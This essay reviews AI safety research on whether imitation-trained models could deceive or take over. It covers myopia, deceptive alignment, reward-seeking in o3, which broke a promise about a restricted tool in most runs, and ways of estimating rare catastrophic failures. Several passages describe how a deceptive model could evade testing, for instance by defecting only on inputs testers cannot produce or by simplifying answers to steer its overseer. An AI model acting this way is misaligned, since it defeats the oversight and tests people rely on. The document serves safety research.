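In a November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper, Cohen and Hutter find such stories implausible for a model trained only to imitate people, because a takeover would be a very poor imitation. They conclude that anyone predicting a catastrophe should have to justify every step of the story, and they reply to six attempts to do so, including the argument from deceptive alignment.

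Cohen and Hutter's response to Yudkowsky's 2008 attention-director argument relies on the claim that the attention director, the part of a predictor that directs its attention, will model its choices as affecting only the current calculation. A good objection is that a predictor of people needs to know a lot about the Earth, and the Earth includes the computer it runs on, so the attention director may seem to get a model of its wider effects without added complexity. They reply that choosing requires predicting the results of options one doesn't take. Knowledge of the Earth covers only what actually happens, so the attention director would need an extra rule connecting each hypothetical choice to changes in one particular machine. That rule makes a model of wider effects more complicated, and nothing in the attention director's experience supports adding it.

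The simplicity-of-optimality argument, from David Krueger (2019), is that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal the way a person would". An imitator might therefore learn the simpler idea from cases where people did very well, and later achieve the goal by drastic means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that assuming people act like people in most situations and optimally in a few would be cumbersome. Besides, no human, even one who spends hours on the wording of a paper, has ever acted optimally in a sense that includes first seizing the world's resources to make success more certain.

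Yudkowsky's rational-subroutine argument (2023) resembles Hubinger and colleagues' point about modelling people. A model that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way, and this reasoning could arrive at controlling humans as a means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that human reasoning is a bit lazy and nothing like an all-out search for the best plan. They also point out that a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do, and that it only produces a plan. It might work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made unless something sends the emails. Imitating a person gives the planner that person's goals and options, but no reason to plan changes to its own machine's memory.

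This reply shows that a model can contain a planner that doesn't control the model as a whole. It is less reassuring about proxies, because the student can pursue a proxy without its planner taking control. The student's answers are supposed to come from planning, so the planning only has to use a slightly wrong standard.

Christiano's Cartesian-demon argument, from 2016, starts from the idea that a very powerful predictor might consider whole universes as possible explanations of its data. In some of them, intelligent beings deliberately produce the same data, hoping that a predictor somewhere will take them seriously and copy a deliberate, well-timed error that serves their interests. The idea of beings pursuing their interests is simple, so the predictor might give this explanation significant weight. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of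 important and exploitable worlds. The predictor could instead suppose that the data come from that range, which is simpler because it leaves the beings out. Both explanations also have to specify where in the world the data come from, so including the beings gives no advantage there.

Christiano thought only that his argument might be correct for the AI systems people will actually build. In *Open question* he attributes the problem to "too much compute", so it should matter less for a distilled model than for an ideal predictor.

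### From one person to an amplified system

Some of these replies don't depend on whom the model imitates. When the teacher is an amplified system, a component that chooses what to think about has no more reason to model outside effects, and the Cartesian demons are no simpler. But the human may quote M's earlier answers in later sub-questions, which would complicate the reply about outside effects by giving M some evidence that its outputs have effects beyond a single calculation.

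Other replies depend on what people can't do. In 2022 the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that might predict its output belongs to a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author won't produce a working plan. This is a good answer for a copy of one person, but if the amplified system is far more capable than any person, a copy of it might produce one.

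Their answer to Krueger also gets weaker. They doubted that anyone could assemble training data in which every action is the best one, since people can't generally recognise the best action. But in Christiano and colleagues' toy problems, the amplified system learned to give correct answers, so "give the correct answer" and "answer as the amplified system would" led to nearly the same answers. As a teacher improves, it will give close to the best available answer to more kinds of question. This is harmless when the task is to work out where a shuffled item ends up, but it could be more dangerous when the task is to produce a plan, because a student that looks for the most effective plan may go beyond anything the overseer would have proposed.

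The simple argument still holds if the amplified system would never attempt a takeover, because a takeover would then be a bad imitation of it. Developers would have to establish that condition separately. Even for individual people, history provides little evidence about what they would do if they suddenly had the power to take over.

Cohen and Hutter also limit their argument to imitation. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues found that keeping such an agent close to an imitator doesn't reliably make it safe. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano said he pictured iterated amplification using a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. The argument also doesn't cover current practice when the teachers are trained with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's are, because a faithful student of such a teacher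 isn't imitating a human.

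## Whether a model trained only to imitate would deceive

Testing a student on a wide enough range of questions should expose an ordinary proxy goal, as Christiano said. It might not expose a deceptive student, which would copy the amplified system's answers for as long as copying served some other goal. But training a student only to imitate is unusually simple. Each step compares the student's answer with the amplified system's answer and adjusts the weights, and then training goes on to the next question. It's not obvious why this would teach a student to wait for a chance to pursue another goal.

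### What deception requires

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model has a motive to deceive only if its goal extends beyond the next update of its weights. It must also predict that training will change it if it gives the wrong answers, and that this threat will eventually end.

Imitation gives the student little reason to acquire a goal that extends so far into the future. The loss compares one answer with one target, and doing worse on one target doesn't reduce the loss on later ones. But the loss doesn't penalize such a goal either. A student that copies the amplified system in order to influence the city in thirty years has the same loss as a student whose goal concerns only the current answer. The student might also get a long-term goal from M, if it starts with M's weights, or from learning to predict people, who often make long-term plans.

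The student will probably learn about training. It has to answer questions on any subject, including machine learning, and the training text of today's language models includes a great deal about how developers train them. The human might even ask it about iterated amplification, for instance to decide how far to trust a helper's estimate. But the student could learn these facts without using them to choose its answers.

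The developers, more than the loss, determine whether the student model M can expect the threat of retraining to end. In iterated amplification, M already helps the human during training, so it can influence conclusions long before the last round. But each round also retrains M, and a model waiting for training to end would have to preserve its goal through every round. If the developers never announced a last round, it would have less reason to wait.

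### Myopic losses, models and behaviour

Myopia might prevent deception, because a model that gave no weight to anything after its present answer would seem to have no reason to wait for a later chance to defect. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH (the tree of humans consulting humans), and non-myopic if it chooses by the output's consequences.

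Impatience alone might not prevent deception. Suppose a model can gain one unit of its own objective now and then be retrained, or behave well for 100 more updates and then gain 1,000 units. If a unit loses 10% of its value with each update of delay, the 1,000 units are worth about 0.03 now, and the model doesn't wait. If a unit loses only 1%, they are worth about 366, and the model waits.

A myopic loss, a myopic model and myopic behaviour are different things. The imitation loss is myopic because it scores each answer separately, but the trained model may still have goals that depend on later answers. A myopic model can also act far-sightedly. Suppose the amplified system recommends buying land now for a railway the city will need in thirty years. A perfectly myopic student, whose only goal is to match that answer, also recommends buying the land, which is what the developers want. By the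 same logic, a myopic copy of a scheming planner would scheme, so myopia is a defence only against deception that starts in the student. One commenter, guessing at Yudkowsky's view, thought myopia just moves the far-sightedness into HCH, which then becomes the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that isn't capable enough.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that a myopic loss gives little reason to expect a myopic model. Suppose an overseer approves of each action according to how much good it will do in the long run, and training rewards the model only for the approval of its next action. To score well, the model still has to work out the long-run effects. Ngo also showed that any such approval score has an equivalent reward for a far-sighted agent. Write A(s, a) for the approval of action a in situation s, s′ for the situation that follows, and γ for the weight the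 agent gives to the next step. The reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=A(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a')$$

If an action has an approval of 8, the best next action has an approval of 9, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 8 − (0.9 × 9) = 8 − 8.1 = −0.1. A far-sighted agent adds the 8.1 it expects later and gets 8 again, so it ranks actions exactly as the short-sighted agent does.

A commenter objected that even random behaviour is optimal for some reward, and nobody concludes from this that random behaviour is dangerous. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed with Ngo that myopic training isn't particularly likely to produce a myopic model, but still saw a benefit in training this way. A small error in a long-term reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome, whereas a small error in the approval of single actions probably won't.

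Ngo asked Hubinger what in the training would favour a student that tries to match HCH over one that just pursues the same goal, if HCH pursues some goal. Part of an answer is that a student that matches HCH copies its odd habits, while one that only shares its goal doesn't and so has a higher loss. But a deceptive student would copy these habits too, so this doesn't help rule out deception.

### Making the human easier to predict

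In iterated amplification, unlike most distillation, the student's answers affect what the teacher says later, because the human uses M's answers to reach conclusions that the next version of M learns to copy. Hubinger points out that a non-myopic model might exploit this by giving simpler, and so less useful, answers to make the human easier to predict.

Suppose the human asks M how a transit plan would affect each district. After a detailed answer, the human is equally likely to reach any of eight conclusions about the plan. The student has to predict the conclusion from the original question alone, so even a perfect student has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. After a bland answer, only two of those conclusions are possible, and they are equally likely.

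When the developers ask the amplified system the sub-question, it always gives the detailed answer. If M gives the bland answer 90% of the time, its loss on the sub-question rises by −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. But the entropy of the human's conclusion falls from 2.08 nats to 1.04, which lowers M's loss by 1.04 nats on each conclusion that depends on its answer. M's total loss is therefore lower if there are three or more such conclusions.

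A myopic model would count only the 2.30 nats and give the detailed answer. Gradient descent doesn't directly train M to simplify either. Each update treats the human's conclusions as fixed and changes the weights to predict them better, which pushes M back towards the detailed answer. M would simplify only if it already aimed to reduce its later loss. Such a model would do even better if it could tell whether it was being scored or only helping the human. It could then answer fully when scored and blandly when helping, and its loss on the sub-question wouldn't rise.

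On-policy distillation can create a similar incentive within a single answer, and in this case gradient descent might teach the student to act on it. If training credits an early word for how well all the later words match the teacher's probabilities, the student gains by steering towards text where it can easily match the teacher. Crediting each word only for its own match removes this incentive.

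Hubinger mentions the simplified answers as a loss of usefulness, not as a danger. But a model that can make the human's conclusions simpler might also be able to push them in a direction that serves its own objective, and the next student would then learn those conclusions as correct answers. Hubinger also hopes that developers could verify myopia more easily than they could detect deception.

### Why a myopic model might still wait

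Even a model that cares only about the present might act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model does, so developers want an agent that reliably presses it. An agent that cares only about the current episode seems certain to press it.

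But the agent may realise that its earlier selves reason exactly as it does. If it presses, they presumably pressed too, so it has 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, they presumably refrained too, so it has 0. An agent that treats its choice as linked to theirs will therefore refrain for the sake of its present score, even though refraining doesn't change the past. Cooperating with similar reasoners in this way is called superrationality.

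The agent may also be unsure where it is in time. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is a 20% chance it is already past that step expects 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 point from pressing the button, so it doesn't press it. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment may find deception worthwhile without caring about the future.

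Xu and Hubinger show the same effect with two selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions. If one chooses to cooperate and the other chooses to defect, each expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is then better for each player whatever the other does.

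In a stranger case, an agent chooses between two buttons. One ends the game and gives the agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to press the second button, but it might be a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether it should exist. If so, pressing the second button makes its existence more likely. A deployed model that reasoned this way might defer to the goals of earlier versions of itself.

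A myopic model could also have any of many goals, such as not pressing the button or doing well in training. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a model is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice. They think "do well in training" is a more complicated goal than most that developers train for, and they don't expect gradient descent to find a path to it where each step improves performance.

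Whether an imitator would deceive depends a lot on its exact objective. If the objective is low loss on its present answer, it might infer that its earlier selves simplified their answers if and only if it does. It might then simplify its own answer, since simpler earlier answers would make its target easier to match. If the objective is to match a fixed target such as HCH, it gains nothing by simplifying, because its earlier selves can't make that target easier.

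Xu and Hubinger suggest designing a "dumb decision theory" whose agents ignore all such reasoning. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, comes close. But it does worse on many of these problems, so an agent that used it would have a reason to rewrite itself. One commenter expected that making sure an AI reasons in the "dumb" way would be about as hard as aligning it.

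### Cohen and Hutter on deception

All of these cases require a model that thinks about its earlier or later selves, and Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator has no reason to do this. They also point out that the 2019 examples of deceptive alignment involve agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the examples don't show that an imitator could become deceptive. They write that claims about what one algorithm will do need more support than an investigation of a different algorithm.

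They imagine a network with two parts. A "subimitator" works out what a person would do, and a "subagent" with its own goal decides whether to pass this on as the network's answer. Training keeps the subagent only if it helps the network predict people. Like the attention director, the subagent has no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the computation of a single answer. It would therefore need an extra assumption, one that doesn't help it predict, to believe that it lives in a lasting machine and that its present answer will change its later weights. It also doesn't need a view about which later network counts as "itself". Physics doesn't settle that question, and existing planning programs work well without answering it.

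This argument is quite convincing for a network that starts with random weights and only ever predicts people, but less so for a student in iterated amplification. M's answers affect the human's conclusions, which M may then have to predict. A student that understood how its sub-answers influence the human could predict those conclusions better, so training might favour the belief that Cohen and Hutter consider useless.

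The student may also have this belief before distillation starts. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a recent language model that occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect its training. It did this unprompted, on tasks that didn't mention training. The model considered that developers might use its outputs for reinforcement learning or for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, as in distillation. Sometimes it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect other goals. The evidence comes from only one model, and Højmark and Newman found the pattern by reading transcripts and didn't measure how often it occurs. Their best guess is that the reasoning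 grew out of reinforcement learning. If so, the finding isn't evidence that imitation alone would produce such reasoning, but a student that started from such a model could inherit it.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that the subagent wouldn't survive training. During training it only ever approves the subimitator's answer, so any of the usual biases towards simple networks should replace it with a constant "yes". Even without such a bias, updates would alter its weights. Its only real choice is whether to approve, which gives it far too little control to cancel a change to a very large number of weights.

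The subagent might share all its weights with the subimitator, but Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to fade even then. They compare this case to a network trained to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If the developers stop training it on recordings, it gradually gets worse at naming artists as its weights adapt to pictures. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the network's design.

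One weakness is that gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it would affect the loss. Let g, between 0 and 1, be how firmly the subagent approves the subimitator's answer. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of

$$p=g\,q+(1-g)\,r$$

where q is the subimitator's probability for that answer and r is the probability the subagent would give it if left to itself. For a weight w that belongs only to the subagent, the gradient of the loss is

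$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial w}=-\frac{q-r}{p}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}$$

If the subagent approves very firmly, a small change in w hardly changes g, so the gradient is close to zero. If the switch is a sigmoid, a common S-shaped function, the slope of g is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The remaining gradient makes the subagent approve the training answers even more firmly, but it doesn't have to change what the subagent would do on other questions.

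Other pressures might still gradually weaken the subagent. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that the gradient doesn't maintain halves in about 23,000 steps, so a short distillation run would leave much of the subagent in place.

Experiments suggest that training can leave unused abilities and behaviours in a network for a long time. The student that started with a bilingual network's weights learned to match an English-only teacher but could still relearn Korean quickly. In 2024, researchers trained a language model to behave badly only under certain conditions, and found that safety training could fail to remove the behaviour. These results count against Cohen and Hutter's claim that training would erode a subagent. They don't count against the claim that imitation wouldn't create one,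 because in both cases earlier training had created the ability or behaviour.

### Training on approval

Developers can use approval-based amplification instead of imitation, in which case the student writes an answer and the amplified system rates it. This would help with Christiano's block-stacking robot, because the human could approve of stacking the blocks slowly without demonstrating it.

Training the student on the overseer's ratings instead of its answers changes what the student gains from misleading people. In imitation, the overseer writes its own answer and a formula measures how far the student's answer is from it. A flattering or manipulative answer gains nothing unless the overseer would have written it too. When the overseer rates the student's answer, anything that makes a bad answer look good raises the score. Making the student myopic doesn't solve this, because the reward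 for fooling the overseer comes immediately. Xu and Hubinger note that a myopic agent that maximises approval even has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry.

One proposed remedy is to get approval from an overseer whom the action hasn't influenced. This can't work perfectly, because the overseer has to learn something about an action to rate it. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example from Ngo about an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve, but an overseer who doesn't read it can't predict the novel's effects as well. If the overseer rejects whatever it can't judge, the agent can do only things whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

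Ngo thought rating the novel one paragraph at a time wouldn't help much. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict where the story is going, and predicting the propaganda in detail means being exposed to it. Ngo accepted Hubinger's point that this argument doesn't apply to imitation, but didn't expect imitation to be competitive with other ways of training.

Myopic training on approval seems to help against manipulation that takes several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines training that optimises only the immediate step with approval that takes the future into account. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced some multi-step "reward hacks", in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan its developers don't want. The new method prevented these hacks even though it couldn't detect them. So a myopic loss can improve behaviour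 whether or not it produces a myopic model. But the method targets multi-step plans, and a single persuasive answer could still fool the overseer.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to care about how developers score it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking differs from deceptive alignment because a model may want high scores for their own sake, but a model that behaves well only to get through training would also show it.

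Asking the model whose preferences it follows wouldn't be reliable, because it might recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then behaves as it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

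They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can't finish the task without it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

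Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. It didn't become much more responsive to the other authorities, so it wasn't just becoming more willing to follow anyone's preferences. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Xu and Hubinger had doubted that a model would acquire the goal of doing well in training, but these results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce something quite like that goal.

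The same training seems to make models think more about oversight. OpenAI reports that, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, its models sometimes reasoned about oversight in such elaborate ways that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which researchers could use to look for the causes of misaligned traits.

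In pure imitation, the student's score depends only on how close its answer is to the amplified system's answer. A reward-seeking student would therefore try to predict what the amplified system would say, which is almost exactly what its developers want. Seeking reward would no longer give the student a reason to imitate if it believed that nobody would compare its answer with anything, as might happen after the last round.

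Imitation could also pass reward-seeking on from a teacher. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested their method for measuring reward-seeking on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They used supervised fine-tuning to make one copy defer to its grader, another to users and the third to OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to favour. Example answers can therefore teach a model to defer to a grader, and a student might learn to do so from the answers of a reward-seeking teacher.

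None of these experiments trained a model purely to imitate an overseer. Researchers could start with a student that has had no reinforcement learning, train it to imitate a teacher that doesn't seek reward, and run the test at several stages of distillation. If the student's sensitivity to its grader stayed the same, this would support Cohen and Hutter's distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning. If it grew, imitation would be less safe than they think.

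## Rare catastrophic deviations and the average loss

Even if imitation rarely makes a student deceptive, developers would want their tests to catch the exceptions. The average imitation loss is almost useless for this, because a student can do something disastrous once in millions of questions without noticeably changing the average.

### Rare failures in a large test

Suppose a distilled model departs from the overseer on one question in 10 million. Each departure costs it 20 nats, which means that it gave the overseer's answer a probability of about two in a billion. The departures add very little to the average loss:

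$$10^{-7}\times 20=0.000002\ \text{nats per question}$$

The developers test the model on a million questions, and its loss varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The standard error of the average is 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001 nats, which is 500 times the effect of the departures. Shrinking the standard error to the size of that effect would take 250 billion questions.

If the developers looked for individual bad answers instead, a million questions would have only about a 10% chance of including even one, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1. A bad answer might also be hard to notice. If a long answer normally has a loss of about 300 nats, another 20 could be mistaken for the effect of an unusual choice of words. After deployment, a billion answers would contain about 100 bad ones.

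Training on random samples has the same weakness. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the samples used in gradient descent may never include a rare dangerous event, in which case the trained model won't account for it.

A clean test does limit how often a model fails. If the true failure rate is r and the developers draw questions independently, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

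$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. So it takes about 3 million clean answers to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million, and 30 million to show that it is below one in 10 million.

Stricter targets quickly become impractical to verify. If the developers want at most a 5% chance of any failure in a billion answers, the failure rate must be below about 5 in 100 billion, and showing this takes about 60 billion answers without a failure. If the human in the amplified system spent one minute checking each answer, this would take about half a million years of full-time work.

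### Malign and benign failures

How much a rare failure matters depends on whether it is benign (incompetence) or malign (competent pursuit of an unintended goal). Christiano drew this distinction in 2018 and counted a failure as benign even if an attacker exploits it, as with a flaw in computer security.

Christiano thought benign failures, like human incompetence, could be very dangerous when the stakes are high, but that ruling them out completely was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures worried him more because they consistently favour the AI's goals over human values and threaten humanity even if no other technology or situation is dangerous. He also thought malign failures were less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

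The line between incompetence and pursuing the wrong goal isn't always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best fits the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is incompetence, but it makes the system search hard for something the person doesn't want. Christiano hoped to separate the two more sharply by building AI that helps people stay in control of it and correct it, instead of AI that searches for the best plan. He called this hope highly speculative.

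If a distilled model misreads a bus timetable once in 10 million questions, a billion answers will include about 100 flawed transit plans, and planners will probably catch most of them. A model with the same error rate but a goal of its own could give its 100 bad answers when they would most advance that goal.

A malign model could also avoid the test by defecting only on questions that its testers can't produce. The 3/r rule applies only to questions from the same source as the test questions. That source gives the questions that trigger defection a probability of zero, so even a trillion clean samples would put no limit on how often the model defects after deployment. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve one day. Testers would have to solve the puzzle to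 write the question that would expose the model. Benign failures have no tendency to avoid the test source, so their rate in testing is a fair guide until people start asking different kinds of question.

A model that can't tell testing from deployment could still defect at random, at a low and constant rate. Suppose it defects once in a billion answers, and gives 10 million answers in training and 10 billion in deployment. It has a 1% chance of defecting during training and is almost certain to defect during deployment. Random sampling could reveal the defections, but the developers would need about 3 billion samples by the 3/r rule.

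### Estimating a risk without finding an example

The usual remedy is to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them, but this covers only the inputs that somebody finds. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wants to calculate the risk from the model's weights without finding any bad input. Write M for the model, D for a source of questions, and C for a "catastrophe detector" that outputs 1 if an answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

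$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how estimating the chance of a catastrophe could take far less work than sampling. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one answer in a million. If someone who understands the model can tell that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes roughly 3 million samples in total, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

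The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that plans a catastrophe would tend to make them occur together.

A rough estimate might still be enough to expose a deceptive model. Even a model that is extremely good at telling tests from real use should sometimes make a mistake and defect during a test. The Alignment Research Center argues that a catastrophic plan is too complicated for a benign model to produce by accident, so even a very small probability of such a plan would distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one.

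The detector is a weak point. The center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI that has more time and can question the model and run experiments. This resembles the overseer in iterated amplification. But the calculation requires the detector to be a neural network, and the amplified system includes a person, so developers would have to train a network to model the overseer's judgement. If the detector has no chance of recognising some kinds of catastrophe, a deceptive model could cause only those kinds.

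One way to calculate the probability is to summarise the activity in the network's first layer, for instance by its averages and correlations, use that to work out the same kind of summary for the next layer, and continue to the output. The center considers this version fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed its values. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the question, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the results match. They always match, but if the summary records only that the property holds half the time, the estimate treats the two results as independent and gives a match a probability of 50%.

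The estimate also applies only to the chosen source of questions, D. Developers don't have to be able to find a dangerous question, but D has to give it some probability. They could widen D by adding noise to the training questions, or define D as everything a team of testers might try. The estimate will still miss any question that D leaves out, even if the model contains information that predicts it. The center hopes to solve this by using whatever information the model has about the questions it will receive, which is itself a hard research problem.

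### Experiments on small networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token. They used language models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens for which these were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

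Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered source where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. If the altered source makes certain inputs 1,000 times more common, each rare output from those inputs counts as a thousandth of one. Two such outputs in 10,000 samples would give an estimated probability of 2 in 10 million.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, estimates how likely a rare output is without having to find an input that produces it. It records the network's final internal activity on many ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target token.

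This method did worse than both importance sampling methods but better than a simple bell-curve estimate, which was hardly better than a constant guess. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A deceptive student that waits for a password would be a similar case.

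These experiments are far from a realistic test of a distilled model. Wu and Hilton specified the input sources exactly and drew each token independently, so an "English" input was a jumble of words. The rare behaviour was outputting a single token, which developers could block. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

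*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, a dangerous error because it makes the model look safe. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. The paper's own method reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the population would correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

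When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition won because it tended to overestimate, which someone deciding whether to deploy a possibly malign model would probably prefer. The new method avoids searching through inputs, but it assumes that the internal states follow a particular heavy-tailed, bell-shaped distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to that assumption.

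Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare events without any samples, but only for untrained networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method tracks averages, correlations and some finer statistics from layer to layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of under 30%. With the same computation, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,700.

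They also used the method for distillation, training a small network to match a larger random one by reducing an average loss that was calculated rather than estimated from samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation. In principle, such training could penalise a rare disaster that never appears among the training questions. But the calculation would need access to the teacher's workings, which isn't available when the teacher is a human with helpers.

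The method may leave out the statistics that matter in a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests building an explanation of the network during training and updating it at every step. In *Competing with sampling*, the center conjectures that a suitable explanation always exists and that a calculation using it can do at least as well as sampling. If finding the explanation took as long as training the network, the whole process would take twice as long, which the center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Wu and colleagues call a version of the conjecture bold, since it implies that someone could predict how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

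### Forecasting from the worst test questions

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach that works on large language models. Most models answer with some randomness, so even a question that usually gets a safe answer has some probability p of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measure p for each test question and use the highest values to predict the highest p among the many more questions asked in a much larger deployment.

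They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}\approx a\psi_n+b$$

Here ψₙ is the score that one question in n exceeds, and the method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For example, suppose one question in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time n grows by a factor of ten. A test of 1,000 questions, nearly all with a p below 10⁻⁴, would therefore predict a p above about 0.2% for one question in 10,000 and above about 1.7% for one in 100,000, which is a real problem at scale.

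Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. The approach also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to these may not match what it would do.

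Measuring p by repeated sampling takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs. They pushed the model's internal activity towards harmful behaviour, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

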